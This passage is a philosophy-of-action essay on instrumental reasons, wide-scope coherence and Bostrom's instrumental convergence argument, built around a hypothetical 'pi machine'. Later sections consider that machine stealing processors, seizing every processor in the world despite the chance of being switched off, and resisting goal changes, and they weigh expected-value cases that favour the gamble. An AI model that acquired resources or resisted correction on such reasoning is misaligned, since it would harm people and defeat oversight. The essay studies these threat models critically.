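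Korsgaard argues that acting requires commitment to a general principle. When I act, I do more than let a desire move my body. She thinks this makes sense only if I can fail to do what I have chosen, and that I can fail only if I have committed myself to a general principle that I might not live up to. Wallace agrees that failure must be possible, but thinks a plan is enough to make it possible. Someone who resolves to burn all the books and forgets the cookbooks in the kitchen has failed to carry out his plan, whether or not he thought it was a good one.

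Korsgaard also tried to allow for akrasia by saying that people sometimes make an exception for the case at hand. Wallace objects that neither way of understanding this works. If the rum buyer accepts that it is all right to give in just this once, he is no longer acting against his own judgement. If he knowingly breaks a principle he still accepts, then choosing to buy the rum can't be the same thing as accepting a principle in favour of buying it.

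A defender of Korsgaard might say that people must see something good in what they choose, even if they think another option is better. This is true of most akratic actions. The rum buyer, for example, presumably expects to enjoy the rum. But Wallace distinguishes believing that something is good from merely having the thought that it is. On the first warm day of the summer term, it may occur to a lecturer that it would be good to spend the day at the beach. He may go without really accepting that the pleasure is a reason to skip his class.

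Wallace supports the distinction by comparing choice with belief. It sounds absurd to say "it is true, but I don't believe it", but not to say "I ought to do this, but I'm going to do that". Choosing something does not seem to commit people to its being good in the way that believing something commits them to its being true.

His one concession to Korsgaard is that people can't easily build long-term plans around goals they reject. If I think it would be best to spend next Saturday in the office reading applications, it would be peculiar to say I intend to stay at home and watch the game, because I would be hoping not to act on that intention. Even the book burner would probably stop if he became interested in a football match on television, since by then the anger that made him want to burn the books would have faded.

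These examples seem to show that people can set themselves goals without endorsing them. Korsgaard could reply that prescribing something to oneself is like giving an order, and that people can order what they do not approve of. She could still explain the book burner's failure to find matches, since he would have disobeyed his own order. But she would have to give up the idea that people always see their goals as giving them reasons, and she would find it harder to explain why an order should have any authority if the person who gave it disapproves of it.

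The concession also matters less outside human psychology. The book burner's goal is unstable because it depends on anger, which fades. A machine could judge that computing pi was pointless and still continue for years, if whatever kept it going did not fade.

### When neither the goal nor the belief can change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* imagines someone who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If he is like most people, he can give up power. But suppose that he is unable to change either the intention or the belief. Kieran Setiya used cases like this in 2007, drawing on a paper that Patricia Greenspan published in 1975, to argue that the wide-scope requirement leads back to the result it was supposed to avoid. The argument runs as follows:

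1. The ruler ought to be instrumentally coherent. That is, he ought to give up the intention to stay in power, or revise his belief about what this requires, or intend to kill his rival.
2. He can't give up the intention to stay in power.
3. He can't revise the belief.
4. So intending to kill his rival is a necessary means to doing what he ought to do.
5. If someone ought to do something, he ought to take any necessary means to it.
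6. Therefore, the ruler ought to intend to kill his rival.

On this argument, the ruler would be obliged to intend a murder, which is the same conclusion that made the narrow-scope version so implausible. It makes no difference how bad his goal is, because the argument doesn't depend on the goal's value. He would be obliged partly because he could not change his mind, which would normally be an excuse at best.

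A weaker version replaces "ought" with "has a reason". If the ruler has a reason to be coherent, and reasons pass to necessary means, then he has a reason to intend to kill his rival. If reasons pass to necessary means at full strength, his reason to intend the killing is at least as strong as his reason to be coherent.

In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Jonathan Way discusses a smoker who can't stop intending to smoke, and thinks that this is at least possible. For readers who doubt this, he adds a device that Frankfurt made famous. Somebody who wants the smoker to keep intending to smoke has the technology to ensure it, but will use it only if the smoker is about to change his mind. If the smoker is never about to do so, nobody interferes with him, but he still could not have given up the intention.

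#### Limiting what passes to the means

One could resist the argument by rejecting step 5. The case of Professor Procrastinate already gave some reason to doubt that people ought to take every necessary means to what they ought to do. In a similar example that Broome suggested to Way, you ought to see the doctor, and you can't do so without taking the day off work. But if you took the day off, you would watch television and never get to the doctor. So perhaps it is false that you ought to take the day off.

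Way replies that the argument needs only a more cautious principle, which covers only means that are both necessary and sufficient. Taking the day off is not sufficient for seeing the doctor. But forming the intention to buy cigarettes would make the smoker coherent, and nothing else he can do would. Broome's example therefore does not refute the argument.

Way also considers the suggestion that the argument depends on a controversial idea, that people have no reason to do what they are psychologically incapable of doing. He answers that the smoker may still have reason to give up smoking, and the argument requires only that he can't. If he ought to give up the intention to smoke even though he can't, it is even harder to believe that he ought to intend to buy cigarettes.

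His own reply depends on a distinction between two kinds of reasons for having an attitude. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if you intend to drink a toxin that would make you ill. Philosophers call the money a state-given reason, because it is a benefit of having the intention, and the illness an object-given reason, because it concerns what you would be intending to do. Some deny that the money is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, and think it is only a reason to try to make yourself intend it.

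Way argues that state-given reasons pass to the means and object-given reasons do not. Suppose the evidence shows that a bridge is unsafe, but Tom can bring himself to believe this only by first coming to trust a fortune teller who says the same. The evidence is an object-given reason to believe that the bridge is unsafe, but it gives Tom no reason to trust the fortune teller. If someone offered him a large reward for believing that the bridge was unsafe, that would be a state-given reason, and he might well have a reason to start trusting her because this would be a way to get the reward.

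So it matters what the reason to be coherent is. Way gives the example of someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and knows that she must stand in line for it. She should either stand in line or forget about the ride, and the obvious explanation is that she can't ride without standing in line. Way takes this fact itself to be the reason. On his view, it counts conclusively against intending to ride while not intending to stand in line. It is an object-given reason because it does so in virtue of how riding and standing in line are related, not because coherence would benefit her. The fact that smoking requires buying cigarettes is also an object-given reason, so it doesn't give the smoker a reason to intend to buy them, even when forming that intention is the only way for the smoker to become coherent.

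The distinction is plausible, and it explains why reasons pass so easily from goals to means in ordinary cases, which involve reasons for actions. But on Way's view, the smoker has conclusive reason not to intend to smoke while lacking an intention to buy cigarettes. Suppose he also has conclusive reason not to intend to buy cigarettes. Since he can't give up the intention to smoke, he can't do both things he ought to do. This conflicts with Kiesewetter's principle of Joint Satisfiability, at least if the principle covers things that people are psychologically unable to do. Someone who accepts that principle will need another reply.

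#### Denying that there is a reason to be coherent

The alternative is to reject step 1. If the requirement to be coherent is like a club rule that nobody has any reason to follow, then the ruler has no reason to be coherent that could carry over to the means. He may be irrational if he does not intend to kill his rival, but it does not follow that he ought to intend it, or that he has any reason to. Broome's doubts about whether rationality gives people reasons favor this alternative.

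Bratman, who traces the reason to be coherent to a reason to govern oneself, thinks this reason is missing only where someone can't revise a goal. Such a person can't govern himself in that part of his life, so he has no reason to be coherent there. The argument therefore fails in exactly the cases that were supposed to cause trouble.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two difficulties for this proposal. First, the proposal implies that rationality sometimes requires people to be coherent when they have no reason to be, which Bratman's account was meant to avoid. Second, it isn't clear that people who can't revise a goal are always incapable of governing themselves. Brunero points out that someone may not know that he can't revise his goal, and might reflect carefully and then decide to intend the means. This looks like self-government, so Bratman would have to say that the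 person has a reason to be coherent, and the argument could start again. The smoker with the hidden intervener, for example, deliberates exactly as he would if the intervener did not exist.

Raz does not need to treat unalterable goals separately, because he denies that people ever have a reason to be coherent. He thinks a person whose goal is murder has no reason to take the means, "not even to avoid the irrationality of not taking them". He compares rationality to hearing. We can have reasons to listen, but not reasons to hear, because we don't decide to hear. Similarly, the ruler's capacity to reason either works properly or doesn't, and being coherent is not a further act that he could have a reason to perform.

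Raz has more need than most philosophers to deny that there is a reason to be coherent. His own argument about the poisoner implies that such a reason would give the ruler a reason to intend the killing, even if the ruler could give up power whenever he liked.

Finally, a philosopher could accept the weaker conclusion that the ruler has a reason to intend the killing, although the reasons against it are far stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the usual explanation of why people don't mention very weak reasons would apply here too. But that explanation does not make it acceptable to conclude that he ought to intend the killing. It is also hard to believe that someone could gain a reason just because he was unable to stop wanting power.

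Denying that there is a reason to be coherent seems the best of these replies. We lose little by denying it, because it has proved so difficult to say what such a reason would be, even for people who can change their minds. The requirement to be coherent may still apply to the ruler, in the sense that something is wrong with him while he has the goal but does not intend the means. But he has no reason to correct this by intending a murder.

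#### How often the argument applies

An inability to give up a goal can be temporary. The smoker may be unable to drop his intention this afternoon but able to book a treatment that would remove it by next month. If so, he can be coherent today only by intending to buy cigarettes, but he could eventually become coherent by having the treatment instead.

The argument also requires that the ruler can't change his belief that only murder would keep him in power. He might change it if he learned something new, such as that sending his rival into exile would work. But he can't give it up merely because it is inconvenient. As long as the evidence clearly supports the belief, a ruler who responds properly to evidence can't abandon it. An agent with good judgement and an unalterable goal would therefore often satisfy both conditions.

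### Three versions of the pi machine

The pi machine could have got its goal of computing digits in several ways, which differ in whether it can give the goal up. Suppose in each case that the machine forms intentions, that it correctly believes it will compute more digits only if it intends to acquire processors, and that it does not yet intend to acquire any.

| How the machine got the goal | Can it give up the goal? | How it can become coherent |
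|---|---|---|
| Its builders wrote the goal into a part of the program that it can't change | No | Only by intending to acquire processors |
| It acquired the goal in training | Perhaps, if its judgements about goals affect what it pursues | By intending to acquire processors, or perhaps by giving up the goal |
| A user told it to compute digits, and it could have declined | Yes, unless doing what users say is itself an unalterable goal | By intending to acquire processors, or by abandoning the task |

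#### A goal fixed by design

If the builders fixed the machine's goal, the machine is in the same position as the ruler. It can't escape the requirement by dropping the goal, which Kant thought people can always do. The only change it can make is to intend to acquire processors, so the wide-scope and narrow-scope requirements don't differ in practice for this machine.

It doesn't follow that the machine ought to acquire processors. Suppose it could get them only by stealing from a hospital. If the argument from unalterable goals were sound, fixing the goal firmly enough would oblige the machine to intend the theft. The builders could then create obligations to steal by writing a few lines of code, which is even less plausible than creating reasons by making a decision. A better view is that the machine would be coherent if it intended the theft, but has no reason to be coherent in this way.

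An agent's behavior is easier to predict when its goal is fixed. If we know that a machine can't give up its goal of computing digits of pi, and that it tends to correct incoherence, we can infer that it will come to intend to acquire processors. We couldn't infer this about someone who might lose interest in pi. But the inference is about what the machine will do, not what it has reason to do, and it would be just as sound if the digits were worthless.

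#### A goal acquired in training

Training repeatedly adjusts a system's internal settings so that behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Nobody has to write a goal down, and the system may end up with one that its builders did not intend. For example, they may have wanted a helpful calculator and produced a machine whose goal is to compute digits.

Among the earlier examples, the machine is most like Korsgaard's animals, whose goals come from instinct and learning. If it can't ask whether digits are worth computing, then on her account it has not prescribed the goal to itself and has no commitment to break. But a system that has learned from a great deal of human writing might have learned to judge goals. It could then resemble the violinist, who did not choose her goal but thinks it is a good one. Or it could resemble the book burner, and conclude that computing more digits is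 pointless while still intending to do it.

Further training could replace the machine's goal, but the machine might still be unable to give the goal up. Similarly, a surgeon might be able to remove the smoker's craving even if the smoker could not stop intending to smoke. For the wide-scope requirement, it matters whether the machine itself could drop the goal, for example because it noticed that it was unwilling to take the means. Whether it has reason to resist when others try to change the goal is a separate question.

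On a value-based theory, the machine's reason to acquire processors still depends on whether more digits would be of some use, even if the machine surprised its builders.

#### A goal assigned by an instruction

Many AI systems get their immediate goals from users' requests. The forum post *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* imagines a future system trained to treat these requests as its primary goals. Only a tag or status distinguishes these requests from the subgoals the system sets itself during a project. The post argues that if the system examined its goals, it would find that the user's request was clearly not its top-level goal, and that it was very uncertain what its top-level goals were.

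If this is right, such a machine would compute digits of pi as a subgoal, for the sake of something else, such as helping users or doing as they ask. A transmission theorist would then ask what reason the machine has to help users or do as they ask. If the user needs the digits to test a new computer, there is a reason to compute them, and so a reason to take suitable means. If the user has no use for them, there might still be a reason to respect the request, but it would probably not justify buying a warehouse full of processors.

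A machine that could decline the request to compute pi can stay coherent without acquiring anything by simply stopping, much as an employee might go back to the manager after discovering that a task would take far more money than anyone expected. But if the machine's final goal is to carry out instructions, and it can't give up that goal, it can decline only if declining fits its instructions. A final goal that can't be changed can make the goals below it unchangeable too, at least while the machine believes they are necessary.

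### Whether an AI system could choose its own values

Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen think that a sufficiently intelligent machine could reject any goal. As Blackman introduces their view in *Existentialist Risk*, anyone who creates artificial general intelligence also gives it the intellectual capacity that freedom requires, including the freedom to reject the values it was given. They conclude that we cannot align such a system's moral values with our own. If they are right, only less intelligent machines could have an unalterable goal, and the argument about the ruler would never apply to the most capable ones.

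Intelligence may not imply freedom. Frankfurt's wanton may be very good at working out how to get what he wants, yet never consider whether to want it. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense does not obviously include the ability to reject a goal either. Tubert and Tiehen could answer that general intelligence is broader than this, and that a system able to do everything people can do would be able to question its goals. That seems reasonable, but such a system might still be unable to give up its goals, like the smoker, who can question his goal as well as anyone.

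A machine that could reject its values might still keep them, just as a violinist who could stop playing tomorrow may have no intention of doing so. Most people keep many of the values they grew up with, and this doesn't show that they lack freedom. So if aligning a system means ensuring that it could never abandon the values it was given, freedom would make alignment impossible. If it means only that the system has good values and keeps them, freedom makes success less certain but doesn't rule it out.

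An older objection is that an agent cannot choose its values from nothing. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, and argued that no principle could decide for him. Charles Taylor replied that the student has a dilemma only because both claims already matter to him. If his choice alone made them matter, he could escape the dilemma by deciding that one of them did not count. Similarly, a machine that set aside all the values it was given would have no basis for choosing new ones. A machine could reject some of its values in light of others, as people do, but the values it started with would still influence the result.

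*Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful about free machines. It describes "natural alignment", in which an AI system keeps its designers' values without being forced to, or comes to share human morality even though the designers failed to specify it. It suggests that this could happen either because moral values are objective, so any rational agent can discover and adopt them, or because an AI system adopts the values that evolved in humans as part of its own view of the world. The paper describes this alignment as voluntary because it accepts that a free agent must be able to do wrong.

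But an agent can discover what is valuable without pursuing it, as Wallace's examples show. The book burner already knows that he should leave the books alone. If moral values are objective, the pi machine might discover that digits are worthless and that hospitals matter, and still go on computing digits. Moral realism would support natural alignment only if the machine's judgements about value also affected its goals. Designers might be able to build such a machine, but being rational enough to make the judgements would not by itself ensure that they affected its goals.

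In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad mention the possibility that some future AI systems will matter morally in their own right. Citing Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, they say that such systems may be owed some autonomy in determining their values. Dale and Saad add that there may be reason to give AI systems some control over their values even if the systems have no moral status, because this could encourage cooperation.

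If machines were owed this kind of autonomy, it would be hard to object merely that their first goals came from someone else, since the same is true of every child. The objection would have to be that their builders made a goal permanent, whereas parents who raise a daughter to love music leave her able to give it up. Making a goal permanent could wrong the machine even if the goal was as harmless as computing pi.

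## Does every agent have reason to acquire resources, whatever its goal?

More processors would help a machine whether its goal is to compute pi, design bridges, or count grains of sand. If some means serve almost every goal, we can say something about what an agent has reason to do without knowing what it wants. Philosophers relied on this idea long before anyone applied it to machines, as Nathaniel Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024).

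On a common interpretation, Kant used the idea that some things are useful whatever one's goals to argue that people ought sometimes to help others. People have limited strength and knowledge, so they will sometimes need help whatever their goals are. Everyone therefore has a reason to want a world in which people are disposed to help each other. The political philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it or their own goals. He thought they would secure an acceptable share of "primary goods", such as income and basic liberties, because these are useful in almost any way of life. Schroeder holds that reasons come from desires. If people can desire anything, it is hard to see how everyone could have reason to be moral. He answers that some actions promote people's desires whatever those desires are.

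Kant's and Rawls's arguments depend on facts about people that may not be true of every agent. A machine far more capable than anyone else might never need help. Rawls was thinking of people who can revise their goals, and money is especially useful to someone who may want something different in ten years. A pi machine with a fixed goal has no use for that flexibility. It may still need processors, but only because of what computing pi involves. So even if all people have reason to want something, we need a further argument to show that all agents do.

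### Bostrom's argument in premises

The older arguments lead to conclusions that most people would welcome, such as that we have reason to cooperate. Bostrom reached the much less welcome conclusion that a machine with the final goal of computing pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources, and that it would turn against humanity if it expected to compute more digits that way.

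Sharadin reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources if, and only if, this would promote one of its goals.
2. For almost any goal such an agent might have, acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources would promote that goal.
3. Therefore, almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

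Sharadin accepts premise 1, which he says almost everyone believes. If you want to stay dry, you have an instrumental reason to put up your umbrella, but not if the umbrella is full of holes. A value-based theorist such as Raz would object that nobody has a reason to do something just because it promotes a worthless goal. But even Raz needs to know which actions would further a goal, so premise 2 matters whichever theory of reasons is right.

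Premise 2 can seem obvious. An agent with more energy than it needs can sell the surplus and buy whatever it lacks, so more energy seems bound to help. Sharadin thinks too much is at stake to rely on this intuition. If the conclusion is true, perhaps nobody should build such machines, or only governments should. He therefore asks what it takes for an action to promote a goal.

### Raising the chance of success

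The most popular view is that an action promotes a goal by making success more probable. Bostrom seems to have meant this, since he defined convergent means as things that would "increase the chances" of an agent's achieving its goal. But an increase has to be measured against a baseline, and philosophers have found it hard to say what that baseline should be.

Suppose the pi machine's goal is to have computed a trillion digits by Friday, and it has time to make only one change before then. If it does nothing, its chance of success is 0.5. If it gathers resources, by ordering processors that may arrive late, its chance is 0.7. Its best alternative is to rewrite its program, which would give it a chance of 0.9. Whether gathering resources promotes the goal depends on the comparison:

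| Baseline | Chance of success at the baseline | Does gathering resources (0.7) promote the goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.5 | Yes |
| Taking the best alternative | 0.9 | No |
| Doing whatever the machine would otherwise have done | 0.5 or 0.9 | Yes if it would have done nothing, no if it would have rewritten its program |
| The chance just before the machine acts | Depends on what it was likely to do | Yes or no |

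Schroeder suggested comparing an action with doing nothing. This gives a sensible result for the processors, but it implies that doing nothing can never promote a goal, because doing nothing can't be more likely to succeed than itself. Sharadin describes Artie, who has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it by doing nothing. The university will reject any applicant who follows up. Doing nothing is the only way for Artie to promote the goal of getting the job, but Schroeder's baseline implies that it doesn't promote that goal.

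Stephen Finlay suggested judging whether an action promotes a goal by comparing the chance of success if the agent performs it with the chance if the agent doesn't. Suppose Artie can now get the job by writing either to the head of the department or to the dean, and would write to the dean if he didn't write to the head. Then writing to the head guarantees him the job, but makes success no more likely than it would otherwise have been. Sharadin takes this to refute Finlay's baseline. Some philosophers disagree because they think that nothing promotes a goal that is already certain to be achieved. *On Promoting the Dead Certain* (2017) defends the probabilistic approach against such examples.

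Eden Lin suggested comparing the chance of success after the action with the chance before it. The earlier chance depends on how likely the agent was to take each option. If the pi machine had an 80% chance of rewriting its program and a 10% chance of each other option, its chance of success was (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.5) = 0.84. Gathering resources would lower this to 0.7. If the machine had instead been 80% likely to do nothing, its chance of success would have been 0.56, and gathering resources would have raised it to 0.7.

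In a similar example from Sharadin, Artie wants tenure and has a 95% chance of getting it by publishing regularly, a 75% chance by publishing sporadically, and almost none by never publishing. Artie is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so the chance of tenure is already about 91%. Publishing sporadically would lower that chance to 75%, so on Lin's view it would work against the goal, although it is far better than not publishing.

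Luke Elson, in *Probabilistic Promotion and Ability* (2019), adds that on Lin's view reasons disappear when people are certain to act on them. If the pi machine was certain to rewrite its program, its chance of success was already 0.9, so rewriting the program would not increase that chance, and the machine would have no reason to do it. This is hard to believe, and it would be especially awkward for anyone who expects highly intelligent machines to act on their reasons.

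### Reasons to do one thing rather than another

Sharadin and Dellsén, in *Promotion as Contrastive Increase in Expected Fit* (2019), conclude that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action, so it is a mistake to look for a single baseline. Gathering resources promotes the pi machine's goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with rewriting the program. On their view, there is no further question about whether gathering resources promotes the goal in itself. When people don't state the comparison, it is usually clear from context.

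Whether a fact is a reason to do something may also depend on the alternative. Justin Snedegar (2013), in *Contrastive Reasons and Promotion*, borrows the example of Julia's birthday, which is a reason to bake her a chocolate cake rather than a meatloaf, but not rather than a lemon cake.

Sharadin uses an example to show why the comparison matters. Almost any goal is easier to achieve after eating people than after eating poison, so Brett has a reason to eat people rather than poison. If you were told only that Brett has a reason to cook and eat people, whatever his goals are, you would want to avoid him. But his reason should worry you only if people and poison are likely to be his only options.

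Sharadin thinks Bostrom's argument has the same weakness. If we compare acquiring extreme amounts of resources with acquiring none, Premise 2 is very plausible, since an agent with nothing can do very little. But the conclusion is harmless unless machines often face that choice. Sharadin suggests we could even prevent that by giving every agent a basic income.

The conclusion would be much more worrying if we compared extreme amounts of resources with moderate ones, because people could live safely alongside machines that wanted only a moderate amount. But Sharadin thinks this comparison makes premise 2 false. If his goal is to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, he is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. If someone's goal is to be middle class, acquiring a fortune would prevent them from achieving it.

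With the suggested basic income, a machine would not have to choose between everything and nothing, but it could still choose between keeping the moderate amount it had and acquiring more. Whether the income made the machine safe would depend on whether acquiring more would serve its goal better than that moderate amount.

### Making the world fit the goal

Sharadin also considers a fit-based account of promotion, which does not involve probability. On this account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better. A goal represents the world as being a certain way, and the world can match that representation more or less closely. For example, if Sia's goal is to count all the grains of sand on a beach, the world fits her goal better when she has counted 99% of them than when she has counted half.

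One attraction of this account is that it covers impossible goals. Suppose someone wants to live forever and can take a pill that would add a thousand years to their life. If living forever is impossible, the pill doesn't make it any more likely, but they still seem to have a reason to take it.

The fit-based account appears to undermine premise 2 even more directly than the comparative one. A world in which Sharadin has a million and one dollars fits his goal of buying gum no better than a world in which he has a million. He argues that having more resources doesn't make the world fit a goal better unless the goal is partly about having resources. Bostrom cannot assume that it is, because his argument is meant to work for almost any goal.

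But this argument would exclude ordinary means too. Suppose a traveller's goal is to catch an early train. That goal isn't even partly about alarm clocks, and setting her alarm the evening before makes the world fit it better only if we include what happens the next morning. But then we should also include what the pi machine does with its processors. If it uses them to compute more digits, the world in which it acquires them fits its goal better.

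Sharadin accepts that resources could make Sia more likely to finish counting. He replies that if this counts as promoting her goal, we are again defining promotion by probability and have to say what we are comparing that probability with. The reply is fair, but it means the fit-based account gives him no independent argument. Sharadin and Dellsén combine fit with probability. They multiply how well each possible outcome fits the goal by its probability, add up the results, and compare the totals for different actions.

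Elson thinks the notion of fit implies too many reasons. He imagines wanting to drive from Montreal to the Pacific and watch the sun set over it, when he has only enough fuel to reach Saskatchewan and there is no more anywhere in the world. A world in which he drives halfway seems to fit his goal better than one in which he stays at home, but he has no reason to set off. Similarly, someone who longs to visit another star has no reason to take a lift to the top of a tall building just because it would bring them slightly closer. In the case of the pill, Elson thinks the reason comes from a more modest desire that usually accompanies the wish to live forever, such as the desire to live much longer.

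### Whether a single baseline can work after all

Elson defends a baseline that Sharadin's examples do not refute. On his view, an action promotes a goal if the agent could have done something else that would have made success less likely, so any action except the worst available one promotes the goal. This gives the right result in all of Artie's cases. Writing to the head of the department promotes getting the job, because Artie could have written to the president of the college, who would have refused. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure, because Artie could have published nothing.

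In a footnote, Sharadin suggests that Elson's view would also undermine Bostrom's argument, because pursuing extreme amounts of resources will not usually outrank every other action. But Elson requires an action to outrank only one other action. By that standard, premise 2 looks true. Acquiring a fortune is seldom the worst thing an agent could do for its goal. Even if the goal is to buy gum, throwing away the dollar it already has would be worse. Someone whose goal is to be middle class might be an exception, but Bostrom allowed for exceptions.

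On Elson's view, then, Bostrom's conclusion is probably true, but it is also much less alarming. Elson imagines wanting to turn $10,000 into $20,000 within ten years. He has five options:

| Action | Chance of having $20,000 in ten years |
|---|---|
| Invest all the money | 0.7 |
| Put it all in a savings account | 0.3 |
| Do nothing | 0.1 |
| Give half of it to charity | 0.05 |
| Give all of it to charity | 0.01 |

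Elson accepts that his goal gives him a reason to give half the money away, because this is better for the goal than giving it all away. He also has a reason not to, because three other options are better still. By the same standard, the pi machine has a reason to smash half of its processors, because smashing all of them would be worse for its goal, but nobody would predict that it will do this. We learn very little from such an instrumental reason until we know how the action ranks against the agent's other options.

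Elson and Sharadin therefore disagree about whether the pi machine has any instrumental reason to gather resources. But they agree about how its options compare, and in the example with the Friday deadline both would say that it has more reason to rewrite its program. Bostrom's conclusion is worrying only if acquiring extreme amounts of resources would often rank at or near the top of an agent's options.

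### When more is better than enough

Bostrom anticipated the objection that some goals are easy to achieve. He described an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it had made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking if it had nothing better to do and gave up nothing to get the resources. Sharadin's example avoids this reply because he wants the gum right now, and extra money would come too late to help. Without that deadline, an agent with the same goal could keep using resources to check that it had bought the gum.

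The condition that resources take no effort to acquire matters because each extra check might raise the chance of success only slightly. Bostrom argued that an agent with advanced technology and no serious rivals could acquire more resources with very little effort. It would need to launch only one self-copying probe, and the copies could gradually spread across much of the observable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to defend it. But Bostrom thought that agents might not find it worthwhile to seek more resources if they couldn't easily acquire or use them, or if they faced equally powerful rivals. His claim was therefore narrower than premise 2, at least about unlimited resources.

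Open-ended goals, such as computing pi indefinitely, seem to strengthen Bostrom's argument. Sharadin has two replies. First, Bostrom would need to show that superintelligent agents are likely to have open-ended goals, and the claim that they could have any goal does not show this. Second, having resources is different from pursuing them. Sharadin would be happy to have many millions of dollars, but he would rather not try to get them. Trying to acquire an extreme amount is usually harder than trying for a moderate amount, and can fail more disastrously.

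How much the risk of failure matters depends on what counts as success. Suppose the pi machine is certain to compute 10 trillion digits if it acquires a moderate number of processors. If it tries to seize every processor in the world, it has a 10% chance of computing 1,000 trillion digits and a 90% chance that people will switch it off before it computes any.

| What the machine is trying to achieve | Result of moderate acquisition | Result of extreme acquisition | Better option |
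|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 trillion digits | Chance of success: 1 | Chance of success: 0.1 | Moderate |
| As many digits as possible on average, with every digit counting equally | 10 trillion expected digits | 0.1 × 1,000 trillion = 100 trillion expected digits | Extreme |
| More digits, but with later digits counting for less, so that 10 trillion are worth 5 and 1,000 trillion are worth 9 | Expected value: 5 | Expected value: 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 | Moderate |

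Sharadin asks whether pursuing extreme resources makes the agent more likely to satisfy its goal. This is the right question if the machine's goal is to compute at least 10 trillion digits of pi, but a goal of computing pi indefinitely is never completed. For the second goal, it is more natural to ask how much progress to expect from the machine. Dellsén (2025), in *Promoting Scientific Progress*, similarly argues that promoting scientific progress roughly means increasing the progress we should expect. By this measure, seizing the processors can be the better option even when it will probably fail. But the last row of the table shows that a goal can be open-ended without favouring such a gamble.

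Sharadin is right that an open-ended goal isn't enough to give an agent most reason to pursue extreme resources. But his second reply doesn't show that such agents are generally better off with moderate resources, because a small chance of an enormous gain can be worth more than a small gain that is certain. The reply also matters less as acquiring resources becomes easier and safer, and Bostrom expected both for an agent without rivals.

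Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, says that a father needs some power and resources to look after his children, but that it doesn't follow that he should always seek more. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point, but answer that Bostrom's argument becomes stronger if we assume more about the circumstances machines will face. If people constantly destroyed and replaced AI systems and frustrated most of their goals, a system might have to choose between seizing power and achieving nothing. The argument would then not need the claim that extreme resources are better than moderate ones, because moderate resources would not be available. But it would depend on how people treat machines as well as on what almost any goal requires.

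Tarsney thinks one of his mathematical results about power gives some support to the claim that resource acquisition is convergent, since money, energy and computing power make agents better at achieving many goals. But he cautions that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to assume that such resources help with every goal, and the goal of being middle class is a clear exception.

### Four verdicts on the pi machine's processors

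Even if acquiring processors would help the pi machine, it may not have a reason to acquire them, because theories of reasons disagree about whether helping with a goal is enough. Suppose that the machine forms intentions, intends to compute more digits, and knows whether it needs processors to do so. The theories from earlier sections then imply the following:

| Theory | Processors are necessary | Processors are merely helpful |
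|---|---|---|
| Value-based transmission | A reason to acquire them, if more digits are worth having | Perhaps a reason to acquire them, if more digits are worth having |
| Desire-based transmission | A reason to acquire them, if the machine desires more digits | Perhaps a reason to acquire them, if the machine desires more digits |
| Intentions as reasons | A reason to acquire them, even if more digits are worthless | No clear reason until the machine decides to acquire them |
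| Wide-scope coherence | Must intend to acquire them, give up the goal or revise its belief | No requirement |

On value-based transmission, the machine has a reason to acquire processors it needs, as long as more digits are worth having. Value-based theorists disagree about processors that are helpful but not necessary. On the liberal view that reasons pass to any means, the machine has a reason to acquire them. On Kiesewetter and Gertken's view, this depends on whether acquiring them is part of an optimal way to compute more digits. In the example with the Friday deadline, rewriting the program is better, so on their view the machine would have a reason to take some means or other, but no reason to order processors.

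Desire-based transmission works the same way, except that the machine must desire the digits, and their worth doesn't matter. Whether it can desire them depends on what a desire is. On Smithies and Weiss's account, for example, a machine without feelings can't desire them.

A desire-based theorist's view of helpful processors depends most on the account of promotion. On Schroeder's baseline, the machine has a reason to order them because doing so is better than doing nothing. On Sharadin's comparative account, it has a reason to order them rather than do nothing, but no reason to order them rather than rewrite its program.

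If intentions create reasons, the machine's intention to compute digits gives it a reason to acquire the processors it needs, however pointless the digits are. On Cheng-Guajardo's and Chang's views, the intention would not give it that reason if the builders had installed the intention. On Chang's view, the intention would also not give it that reason if computing digits was clearly a waste of electricity.

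An intention to compute digits does not favour ordering processors over rewriting the program, since either would serve it. The intention could give the machine a reason for both, but this would require a further principle about means that are helpful but not necessary, and that principle would raise the same disputes about transmission. If the machine decides to order processors, it then has a new intention, which could create a reason to take the necessary steps, such as paying for the processors.

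Wide-scope coherence only rules out keeping the goal of computing pi, and the belief that processors are necessary for it, without intending to acquire them. It does not give the machine a reason to acquire anything. If processors would merely help, a machine that passes them up may be bad at computing pi, but its intentions and beliefs are still coherent.

### Between coherence and worth

These results suggest a trade-off between covering more goals and covering more means. The requirement to be coherent applies even if the goal is worthless, but only to means the agent believes are necessary. Value-based transmission can extend to means that merely help, but only if the goal is worth pursuing. None of the philosophers discussed here draws this conclusion, which is an inference from their separate principles.

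If it is correct, neither theory supports the claim that every agent has a reason to acquire resources for the sake of its own goal. Bostrom's examples include pointless goals, such as counting grains of sand, and his convergent means only have to raise the chance of success. Desire-based transmission comes closest to supporting his claim, because it can cover helpful means to worthless goals. But it applies only to agents with desires, and if it covers every helpful means, it also implies that a president with a headache has a reason to launch a nuclear missile.

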